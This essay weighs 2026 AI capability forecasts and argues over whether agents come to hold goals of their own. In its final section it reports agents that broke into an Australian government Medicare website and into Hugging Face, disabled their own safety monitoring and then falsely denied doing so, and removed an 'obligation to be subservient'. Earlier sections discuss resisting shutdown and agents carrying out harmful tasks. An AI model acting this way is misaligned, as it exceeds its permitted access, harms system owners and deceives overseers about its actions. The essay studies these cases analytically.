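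The fitted curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. Longer tasks in that range were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's graph.

To check that the flexible curve wasn't fitting noise, they divided the groups of related tasks into five parts, fitted the formulas to four and predicted the results on the fifth. Their two versions did better than a straight-line formula on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the formulas gave nearly the same results, so the correction changes the earlier part of the trend more than its latest points.

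They don't dispute the exponential growth, and one of their results supports it. When they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, the rescaled estimates matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's straight line may therefore represent ability at software tasks well, even where the hours on its axis are misleading.

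This matters more as tasks get longer. The old tasks went up to about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If month-long tasks are hardly more difficult than week-long ones, a small gain in ability could raise the horizon from a week to a month. If they are much more difficult, the horizon could stall even as models kept improving.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a reason to expect that, beyond some length, longer tasks are not much harder for agents. Debugging one failing test is nearly impossible to divide among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long software project is easier to divide, and a project that takes years almost always has to be divided. Many long projects may therefore consist of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that consistently finish 80-hour tasks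 could make progress on projects of almost any size, with some agents assigning work to the others.

Cotra doubts that splitting long projects into separate tasks will fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project. Splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who lack that understanding might itself take two months. But her argument also raises a problem for METR's measure, which excludes bundles of separate tasks, so there may be few genuine tasks left to measure among the longest ones.

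### How the forecasters did

Cotra, who now works at METR, had made her own forecast on 14 January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours for the end of the year, and she raised this to a median of 24 because progress might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance each to less than about 15 hours and more than about 40.

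Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later. Cotra didn't take its estimated 12-hour time horizon literally, but she noticed that the model had completed 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. On 5 March she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts already seemed much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

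By September, GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of one working week had reached the top of her January range. If the longest horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would be around 80 to 100 hours at the end of December. Her January median would then be too low by a factor of three or four, and her revised forecast slightly too high. The revised forecast was better, though she made it after a single new result with a very large margin of error.

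In an October 2026 tally, Benjamin Todd found the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. AI experts came closer than superforecasters and the public but still predicted progress that was too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Cotra and Todd had both chosen a number between the old pace and the new one. That is reasonable when nobody knows which pace will last, but the estimate will be too low if the faster pace continues.

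A tally made a year earlier would have supported a different conclusion. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 arrived that month with a horizon of a little over two hours. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, with no very large jumps. Opus 4.6 probably passed eight hours the following February, so the fast forecast was only about six months early. Still, anyone who took the missed forecast as a reason to expect slower progress would have predicted 2026 poorly.

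Detailed models of AI development did not prevent such surprises. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts in November. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution. The forecasters called this acceleration very unexpected. They now all think that, if nobody deliberately slows down, AI will probably replace a company's whole human research staff in 2027, to the company's advantage. Previously, the most bullish of them gave even odds of this happening before 2029. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, so a large change in the AI Futures Project's forecast rests on an uncertain number.

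Other evidence suggests that forecasts based on test results are too high for ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's graph with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if real work followed the same trend, it would be 18 months behind at the November pace. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, so the delay may be getting longer. His comparison uses horizons inferred from a general capability index, which adds some uncertainty, but hardly enough to explain a factor of 33.

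Epoch AI's own tests support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organisation's standard for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores of any models on Epoch AI's capability index.

METR's November tests included work that depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Cotra had given a 10% chance that AI would take over all AI research by the end of 2026, and these results make that very unlikely. In March she had thought it much more likely within three to five years, but said that for the first time she saw no solid trend showing that it wouldn't happen soon. One round of judgment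 tests doesn't supply such a trend, because it doesn't measure how fast the models are improving.

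## Goal pursuit: whether it grows with capability

METR gives its agents a goal with every task, so longer time horizons are not in themselves evidence that agents have goals of their own. But an agent that works for a week has to stay on task despite failed tests, missing files and plans that don't work. If agents complete longer tasks partly by pursuing goals more persistently, purpose rises with capability, and a forecaster doesn't need to assume it at the start.

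### Finding a way round obstacles

Nate Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argued that being able to do long tasks and wanting things are more or less the same fact. He pointed out that language models were still poor at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and he expected this ability and their wanting to increase together. He was replying to people who said that language models had turned out not to want much, and that those who had predicted goal-seeking AI should change their minds.

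He uses "wanting" to mean only a pattern of behaviour. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A homing torpedo passes a similar test. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, whatever was going on inside it.

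He reasons that events keep disrupting long plans. A system that switched targets whenever a plan failed would rarely reach its original one, so a system that reaches it reliably must detect the problem, work around it and return to the target.

Some evidence fits this. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes simple tests of traits such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on the programming test SWE-bench, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. However, newer models do better on almost every test, so two scores can rise together without either ability depending on the other.

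The argument so far works just as well for an assigned goal, such as the address a passenger gives a driverless car. To extend it to a system's own goals, Soares needs to claim that the target a system learns to pursue can differ from the one its developers trained it on. He admits he gives even less argument for this claim. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans came to want good meals, warmth and admiring friends, and they later invented birth control. Soares thinks an AI's target is very unlikely to match its developers' intention exactly. If it doesn't, developers who try to shut the system down become another obstacle to that target.

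What a model learns to do sometimes differs from what it was trained to do, though the difference can be harmless. The blogger theviolethour discusses InstructGPT in *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*. OpenAI trained this model to follow instructions in English, and it also followed them in French. It had learned something broader than its training target, but it was still following instructions.

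A later reviewer of Soares's post accepted the link between long tasks and persistence but saw three ways to avoid the bad outcome. An AI might want to act with integrity more than it wants to achieve its other goals. Its goal might be of a kind that doesn't lead it to betray people. Or people might choose not to build AI that pursues long tasks by itself, but developers are already building such AI, which leaves only the first two.

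### From a thermostat to a mining empire

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, answered a more general version of Soares's argument a year before he wrote. She thinks people conflate several kinds of goal-directedness. Businesses want software that can take an objective and work out how to achieve it. The fear of AI seizing control rests on a much stronger kind, *utility maximisation*, which means always choosing the action that scores best on one consistent scale of outcomes. Demand for useful software doesn't show that anyone will end up with a maximiser.

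No physical system can maximise perfectly, because the calculations are too large, so Grace describes a range of systems. A thermostat is at one end, and a thermostat that also controls the windows is further along. A system near the other end would upgrade the house, buy research and build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 °F (20 °C). A system can make an outcome much more likely without taking every opportunity to bring it about.

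She imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules. It might do the job very reliably, but it wouldn't search for strange new ways to get a tidy house, such as locking the family out. She also expects buyers to prefer systems that fall well short of maximising, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company in ways nobody foresaw.

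Part of this is out of date. In 2022 Grace guessed that machine learning was producing something closer to the rule-following robot. Agents now work on a task for days, and METR has to check their runs for unintended tricks, which are the kind of strange route the robot wouldn't find. But an agent that exploits a flaw in a scoring program wouldn't necessarily seize a data centre to raise its score. Her distinction is a matter of degree, so the open questions are how far along the range current systems are and whether they move along it as they become more capable.

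### Why different goals call for the same means

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that the same means are useful for many different goals. Money, energy, information and staying in operation help with almost anything. Grace gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but if each project might fail for lack of energy, they will probably compete for it.

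This doesn't by itself imply a drive to take over the world. As theviolethour puts it, instrumental goals inherit their greediness from final goals. Someone who wants to be a good father needs some money to look after his children, but not all the money there is. Anyone arguing from shared means to catastrophe must first show that AI systems will have goals broad enough to threaten civilisation.

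A modest goal isn't quite enough for safety, though. Suppose each extra unit of resources halves the chance that a plan fails:

chance of success = 1 − (1/2)^units

A system that needs only a 99% chance of success stops at seven units of resources, which give it 99.2%. A system that maximises its chance of success always gains something from another unit, even if its only goal is to deliver one cup of coffee. It stops only if acquiring more resources would set back another of its goals. Instrumental convergence therefore depends on the premise that a system either has a goal without limits or maximises a limited one without restraint.

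Even a modest goal could lead a system to avoid shutdown, because almost any unfinished task gives it some reason to keep running. But the system would do so only if that reason outweighed everything else it had learned to respect. A person who wants to finish a report, for example, usually still goes home when the building closes.

### How hard models try

A low score can mean that a model lacks the ability or that it didn't make much effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

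goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (full-ability result − random result)

The researchers gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement had a random error of around 10%. The researchers also tested how accurately each model measured a single block when that was its only task, then simulated the towers it would build with that accuracy.

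With four blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the tallest two make 17 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm but actually averages 16.2. It scores 1.2/1.8, or 0.67.

Most models scored below 1. All the models took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then went ahead after measuring each one once. Telling a model to "really go for it" raised its score, but not to 1.

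More able models didn't consistently try harder. GPT-4o built towers to order almost perfectly but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan the tower, so it got a lower score for goal-directedness. The models' ranking was similar across tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable. But Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because these kept inventing the simulation's replies. Persistence has probably risen since then, judging by the TasteVal results. The block test also measured only effort towards the assigned goal. Developers may have trained some models to be brief, which would give those models a reason to take fewer measurements.

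Agents can also fail by pursuing a task they should question or refuse. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) wrote 90 such computer tasks for *Just Do It!?*. One was to create a 20,000 GB partition on a disk that can't hold it. Another was to post the contents of a file as a comment, where the file contained a death threat. An AI judge recorded whether each agent set out to do the undesirable thing and whether it succeeded.

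| Model | Set out to do it | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% |
| Average of nine models | 80.8% | 41.3% |

The two small models were about as willing as GPT-5 but succeeded less than half as often. Here greater capability made agents better at completing the tasks but not more inclined to attempt them. The researchers refined the tasks until they reliably provoked this behaviour, so the 80.8% figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. A small model may also press on because it doesn't understand what is wrong with the request, rather than because it is intent on the goal.

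In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed an agent's surroundings to test what it is drawn to. They asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to move to a square on a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the square every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with the useless key about two-thirds of the time.

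The agent's tendency to seek keys without being told to could be a very small version of a goal of its own, or equally a habit learned from descriptions of games, in which keys usually matter. Nobody tested whether the agent would overcome obstacles to get a useless key, as Soares's definition requires.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such test can be objective. If a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, its goal might be that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. In a maze without cheese, wandering is as good a way of seeking it as any other, so a mouse that wants cheese looks the same as one that doesn't. Behaviour seldom fits only one description of a goal, as they say, but an experimenter can rule out some descriptions by swapping the cheese for bread. A safety test doesn't need to find the one true goal if it can show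 whether a system resists shutdown in many different situations.

### Consistent mistakes and scattered ones

A system that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask whether the failures of more capable models look more like the pursuit of a goal. They divided error into two parts:

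error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always answers 10 has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias. A model that answers 10 half the time and −10 the other half has the same squared error, all of it from variance. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

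They ran each question at least 30 times on Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family, using exam questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that were inconsistent. This held even among repeated attempts at the same question, even though longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones.

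Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but slightly more scattered errors on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. The researchers concluded that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

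That conclusion is too strong, because the measure captures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not how much error there is. The blog post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) describes a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It counts as extremely incoherent because nearly all its error comes from variance, yet it makes hardly any errors. A model that gave the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. Variance's share of error can also rise while a model becomes more reliable. If total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10 and variance's share rises from 50% to 80%, variance still falls from 0.20 to 0.08. Agents could therefore finish ever longer tasks while a growing share of their remaining errors was random.

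In a reply to RobertM, one of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. Others objected to the explanation of the results. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* points out that on some questions a long chain of reasoning can plausibly lead to more of the possible answers than a short one, so the link between length and inconsistency might come from the questions rather than the models. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

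A more basic difficulty with using these results to forecast goals is that a wrong goal had little chance to appear. Most of the tasks had a correct answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models' training had not rewarded the wrong thing in any important way. They worry that where training does reward the wrong thing, the resulting error will dominate as models improve, because the other errors will shrink towards zero.

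### Preferences that may not motivate

Consistent preferences could be an early sign of goals. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these descriptions to 23 models and asked which event each model would prefer, repeating each question with the order reversed.

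If a model prefers parrots to money, money to holidays and holidays to parrots, its preferences form a cycle and no ranking can represent them. Among three options, a model that chose at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. In the largest models the rate was below 1%. The researchers then fitted a formula in which each outcome has an average value, μ, and an uncertainty, σ:

chance of preferring x to y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

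Φ turns the difference in value into a probability. The formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted value more than 60% of the time.

Some of these preferences were unintended. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. More capable models were also more opposed to future changes in their preferences, as instrumental convergence would predict. But their preference for outcomes that would give an AI power without coercion didn't grow with capability, and they became more averse to power gained by coercion, whereas a general desire for power should have made them favor both kinds more.

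A model can rank outcomes without doing anything to bring them about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They first repeated the preference measurement, and the fitted rankings predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. Then they asked each model for essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work was the best. The outcome was sometimes near the top of that model's ranking and sometimes near the bottom.

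Blinded AI judges preferred the work models did for the outcome they liked better 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, since work done under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. The use of the prize money could also affect their work. When winning would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work done with no sponsor.

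This is good evidence against treating a preference ranking as a set of goals. By Soares's definition, a model that won't write a better essay for an outcome doesn't want that outcome much. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but that wouldn't obviously explain why they did worse when the cause was harmful. The consistency may also depend on how researchers ask. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports that no single ranking of values could reproduce six models' estimates of things such as how much a person would pay for a flight or a hotel. However, the models were judging somebody else's preferences, not their own.

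As models have become more capable, they have become more consistent in their stated preferences and better at completing the tasks people give them. None of these experiments shows a growing tendency to work towards outcomes that nobody asked for.

### An AI that nobody built for conquest

Some sceptics accept that an AI could acquire a harmful goal but doubt that it would be good at achieving it. Developers fix the flaws that hurt a system's performance at its intended job and leave many others unfixed. The chess champion Bobby Fischer believed absurd conspiracy theories, but they did not make him worse at chess. On this view, an AI trained to write software or run a company would make elementary mistakes if it tried to take over a country.

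The jobs have a lot in common, which weakens that argument. Companies want AI that can plan, persuade people, find security holes, direct other agents and manage large organisations, and all of these abilities would help with a takeover. Skills also carry over to tasks that nobody selected for. People did not evolve to solve differential equations, yet they can learn to do it.

The sceptics' better argument is that an AI seeking control would face rivals, both people and other AI systems, and some would specialise in stopping it. Being good at many things might not be enough to beat them all. This makes the danger depend much more on how unevenly capability is spread than on whether anyone built the system for conquest. A clumsy attempt could still do great damage before it failed.

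### Do dangerous goals have to evolve?

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), thinks the fear of AI domination comes from using the word "goal" for two different things. Evolved creatures have drives that persist in every situation and serve a self that tries to survive, while software has narrow, context-dependent targets and no wish to survive. Natural selection produced the drives because genes that promoted their own spread became common. A deployed language model gains nothing from deceiving anyone, since its success doesn't lead to more copies of it. Boudry compares AI to domesticated animals, whose breeders shaped them for centuries without understanding genetics. But he fears AI systems that copy themselves in the wild, where natural selection could give them drives of their own, and he supports a ban on releasing them.

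Intelligence alone doesn't bring a survival instinct, but Soares's argument doesn't depend on one. If reinforcement learning rewards a system only when it finishes a task, training could teach it to avoid interruptions. It would then resist shutdown in order to finish the task, even with no interest in surviving for its own sake.

Three biologists and AI researchers had written that deceptive behaviour already emerges in training and might soon give AI leverage over people. Boudry replies that this is only the appearance of deception, just as a chatbot that declares its love shows only the appearance of romance. The difference may not matter much to the person misled, and Boudry concedes that the appearance can be worrying enough.

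Forecasters at the AI Futures Project defend talk of AI "drives" by saying that people inside the leading companies find it useful for predicting what models do. This is Dennett's intentional stance, which is justified only if it predicts well. Boudry doubts that the drives of any one AI system fit together well enough to treat it as a single agent. Zhou and Ackerman's results support him so far, because knowing what a model preferred didn't help them predict how well it would work. One of Boudry's readers replied that agents now pursue goals for longer and longer, and expects them soon to have goals that stay fairly stable over long periods. This is Soares's argument again, and it has the same gap, since pursuing an assigned goal for a long time doesn't show that an agent has a goal of its own.

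Domestication is also less reassuring than it sounds. Breeders selected border collies to herd sheep, and many will herd children if there are no sheep. Boudry could reply that breeders started with the wolf, which already had a drive to hunt. But AI developers start with text written by people, who also have many drives, and he accepts that models can mimic deceptive humans.

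## The agent incidents of 2026: whether harm requires intent

An AI system can break into a computer without having a predator's drives. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a closed part of an Australian government website while looking up a statistic. The breach tests the claim that a system without desires won't do anything dangerous.

### The search for a spending figure

OpenAI had asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that such questions train models to find and interpret public information. The model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

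The agent had trouble finding the figure. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then went to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It gained non-public access to the site, read internal files and source code, and wrote files to the server. This happened early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

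The direct damage seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records, and in *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026) Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence that any individual had been affected. But early accounts of an incident like this warrant some caution. In its first notice to the government, OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys, but in a later statement it listed credentials among the things the model retrieved.

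OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, until 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach. It emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next day, and Albanese told the country on 24 September.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its response, and said it had not authorised the access. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, when the company conceded it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

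Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and said that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer, if you like". That remark takes Dennett's intentional stance and describes the behaviour well. The agent also passes the test for purpose that Rosenblueth and colleagues set in 1943, because it found another route to the same end when something blocked its path. But OpenAI had assigned that purpose, and the company says that the agent was still searching for the original figure when it read source code.

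### Nineteen published cases

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Many came to light because of a case in July, when an agent reached the open web during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a well-known startup that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented incident", according to Scimex's *OpenAI agent hacks startup by itself*. After the hack, OpenAI reviewed its earlier training and tests and found the Australian cases.

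The Medicare breach is the clearest example of an assigned goal pursued too far. The same review found that agents had collected crime and health statistics from three other Australian sites. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, they downloaded data that appears to have been public, and they tried and failed to get past access controls. The Hugging Face case is probably another example, since an agent in a test has a task to complete.

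Other cases are harder to classify. In September OpenAI published six that involved unreleased models. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* lists hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online among the behaviours. An agent might misuse a credential or move a file because that is the quickest way to finish a job. Similarly, if training rewards work that looks successful, a model may learn to hide errors without having any goal beyond a high score.

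One of the six incidents sounds much more like rebellion. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". The words are alarming, but models learn from human writing, which is full of servants and machines that throw off their masters. This single act doesn't show that the agent would seek independence in other situations.

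On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases for which it had no satisfying explanation. ABC News reported, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence.

Drawing a trend line through these cases would be a mistake. OpenAI chose which ones to publish, and it found many of them by searching old records, so the cluster in May and June may partly reflect where it looked. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems, which could raise the count even if agents behaved better. The rate is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many cases the review missed.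 Information Age reports that the review covered "billions" of training and test runs. If that means two billion, and all 19 cases came from them, there was about one known case per 100 million runs.

### How to look for a goal of its own

An experimenter could learn more about why the Medicare agent broke in by repeating the task with the spending figure on the first page of the public website. An agent that breaks in only to get the figure would copy it and stop. One that still explored the server would be more like the agent on the grid that picked up a key when there was no door to open.

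The experimenter could also ask for something unrelated, such as fish catches in Tasmania, and see whether the agent still tried to get into health systems. Another test would be to cancel the task halfway through. The assigned goal would then give the agent no reason to continue, although a badly trained agent might carry on out of habit. The best evidence that a system has its own goal would be the same unrequested outcome across many different tasks, especially if the agent neglected its assigned work to pursue it.

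The published facts about the breach show no sign that the agent wanted power over computers for its own sake. An agent with that goal would have had a reason to keep a way back in, but OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of the model establishing ongoing access. This evidence is fairly weak because it comes from the company responsible and concerns one run.

The monitoring cases need a different test. If a monitor slows an agent down, disabling it may just be a way to finish sooner. Researchers could give agents tasks in which the monitor does not hinder them and see whether they still disable it.

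### Singer's formula

People who believe that harm requires intent have a formula on their side. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the defence analysts' rule that threat equals capability times intent to a 1958 paper by the American political scientist J. David Singer. His version was

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Singer's formula multiplies estimated capability by estimated intent, so the perceived threat is zero if either is zero. He was writing about disarmament in the Cold War, and the formula suggests that you can calm a frightened rival either by giving up weapons or by convincing it that you won't use them.

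Assessing danger requires considering intent, because ranking threats by capability alone would put allies and doctors too high on the list. France has enough nuclear weapons to destroy London, but the British don't worry about a French attack. A surgeon is better with a knife than most muggers but much less likely to attack someone with one.

The words "perceived" and "estimated" are easy to overlook, though. Singer's formula describes what a government believes about a rival, not how much danger it is in. Nobody at Services Australia had any reason to think that OpenAI meant it harm. They would have correctly estimated the intent as zero, but the agent still got in.

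Singer also thought that hostile governments tend to infer intent from capability, taking a rival's new missiles as proof that it plans to use them. Capability and intent are then no longer independent terms. People can make the same mistake with AI by treating an agent's skill at getting round obstacles as evidence that it wants to harm them.

### Risks that nobody intends

Engineers who study accidents leave intent out. Someone assessing a chemical plant asks how often a valve will fail and how bad the leak would be:

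risk = likelihood × severity

Earthquakes are dangerous even though they have no intent. Analysts of natural hazards usually also consider how many people are exposed and how well their buildings would hold up. Some engineers also score how hard a fault is to detect, which fits the OpenAI cases well. The company took nearly eight weeks to record the Medicare breach, and Forlini reports that it didn't discover or disclose two of October's four cases, which it flagged as "critical," until months later.

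Using a different formula can reverse a verdict. The table compares an imaginary research agent with an imaginary gang of hackers. The numbers are invented, except for the agent's breach rate, which roughly matches the one known case per 100 million runs.

| | Research agent | Gang of hackers |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (0 to 1) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Intent to harm (0 to 1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| **Perceived threat** | **0** | **0.24** |
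| Tasks or attacks a year | 1 billion | 20 |
| Chance that one causes a breach | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 20 |
| Breaches a year | 10 | 1 |
| Average cost of a breach | $200,000 | $1 million |
| **Expected loss a year** | **$2 million** | **$1 million** |

Only the gang is a threat under Singer's formula, even though the agent's expected loss under the engineers' formula is twice the gang's. If a new version of the agent gets past twice as many barriers, its expected loss doubles to $4 million. If its makers then add network restrictions that stop nine breaches in ten, the expected loss falls to $400,000. The perceived threat under Singer's formula stays at zero throughout, so the formula doesn't measure either change.

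Singer's result also depends heavily on intent, the hardest number to estimate. An analyst who put the agent's intent at 0.3 instead of zero would get a threat of 0.27 and rank the agent above the gang.

The engineers' formula also has a weakness when an agent is persistent. Suppose that each possible way into a system has a 1% chance of being open. A faulty program that tries one at random gets in 1% of the time. An agent that tries 100 of them gets in 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), if the chances are independent. Unlike an earthquake, an agent can keep looking for a weak point after one attempt fails. A safety analysis of agents therefore needs to measure how hard they pursue a goal, but it doesn't need to assume that they mean any harm.

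The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) examined the government's response in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. It found that incident procedures worked well for malicious activity but were not designed to recognise an AI-driven incident like this one. Officials were unsure whether the incident was new in kind, so the government didn't consider its wider implications early on. PM&C advises agencies to reassess their plans because AI will change the likelihood and severity of many kinds of hazard, not only cyberattacks.

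Intent still matters for blame. Albanese sought urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. To commit the basic Australian offence of unauthorised access to restricted data, a person must intend the access and know that it is unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI seems to fit that description. A duty to report incidents by a deadline would apply regardless of intent, and the review recommends that the government consider one.

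### Intelligence without ambition

The best-known defence of the view that harm requires intent comes from Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, and the psychologist Steven Pinker. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate, and that humans have one because our ancestors lived in groups where rank brought advantages. LeCun often cites orangutans, which are highly intelligent but mostly live alone and show little interest in ruling one another. Pinker argued similarly in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end and doesn't supply the end.

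A high score on a capability index is no evidence of ambition, but that argument rules out only harm that comes from a wish to dominate. The Medicare agent caused harm in a different way. It broke into a government server to get around an obstacle to answering a question, which required no wish to dominate anyone.

Pinker questioned stories about machines that carry out an order disastrously. He doubted that a system could be clever enough to do great damage yet too stupid to understand what people meant, and he pointed out that engineers test their products before releasing them. The first objection looks weaker after June, because the agent was skilled enough to break in and either failed to recognise that OpenAI wouldn't want this or recognised it and went ahead. The second is weaker too, because the break-in happened during training and testing and involved a model that OpenAI never intended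 to release.

LeCun's answer holds up better. In a 2019 exchange, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the example of a robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch the coffee. LeCun replied that designers would have to be very foolish to build such a machine without safeguards, and that they could add more when something went wrong. OpenAI did add network restrictions and monitoring after the breaches. But LeCun's argument is about how careful makers are, which is no reason to score a system's danger as zero.

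People can also supply the intent. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, and that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. Singer's formula still works in such cases if the analyst scores the person and the tool together. If the gang in the table got control of the research agent, which has no intent of its own, the pair would have a capability of 0.9 and an intent of 0.8, for a threat of 0.72, three times the gang's score by itself.

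The Medicare breach was not a catastrophe. It shows that an agent can break into a system without anyone intending it, but it is weak evidence of how bad such an accident could be. The same persistence would be far more dangerous in a power station's control system than on a website full of statistics, and the people who deploy agents decide whether to give them that kind of access.

### Where an assigned goal runs out

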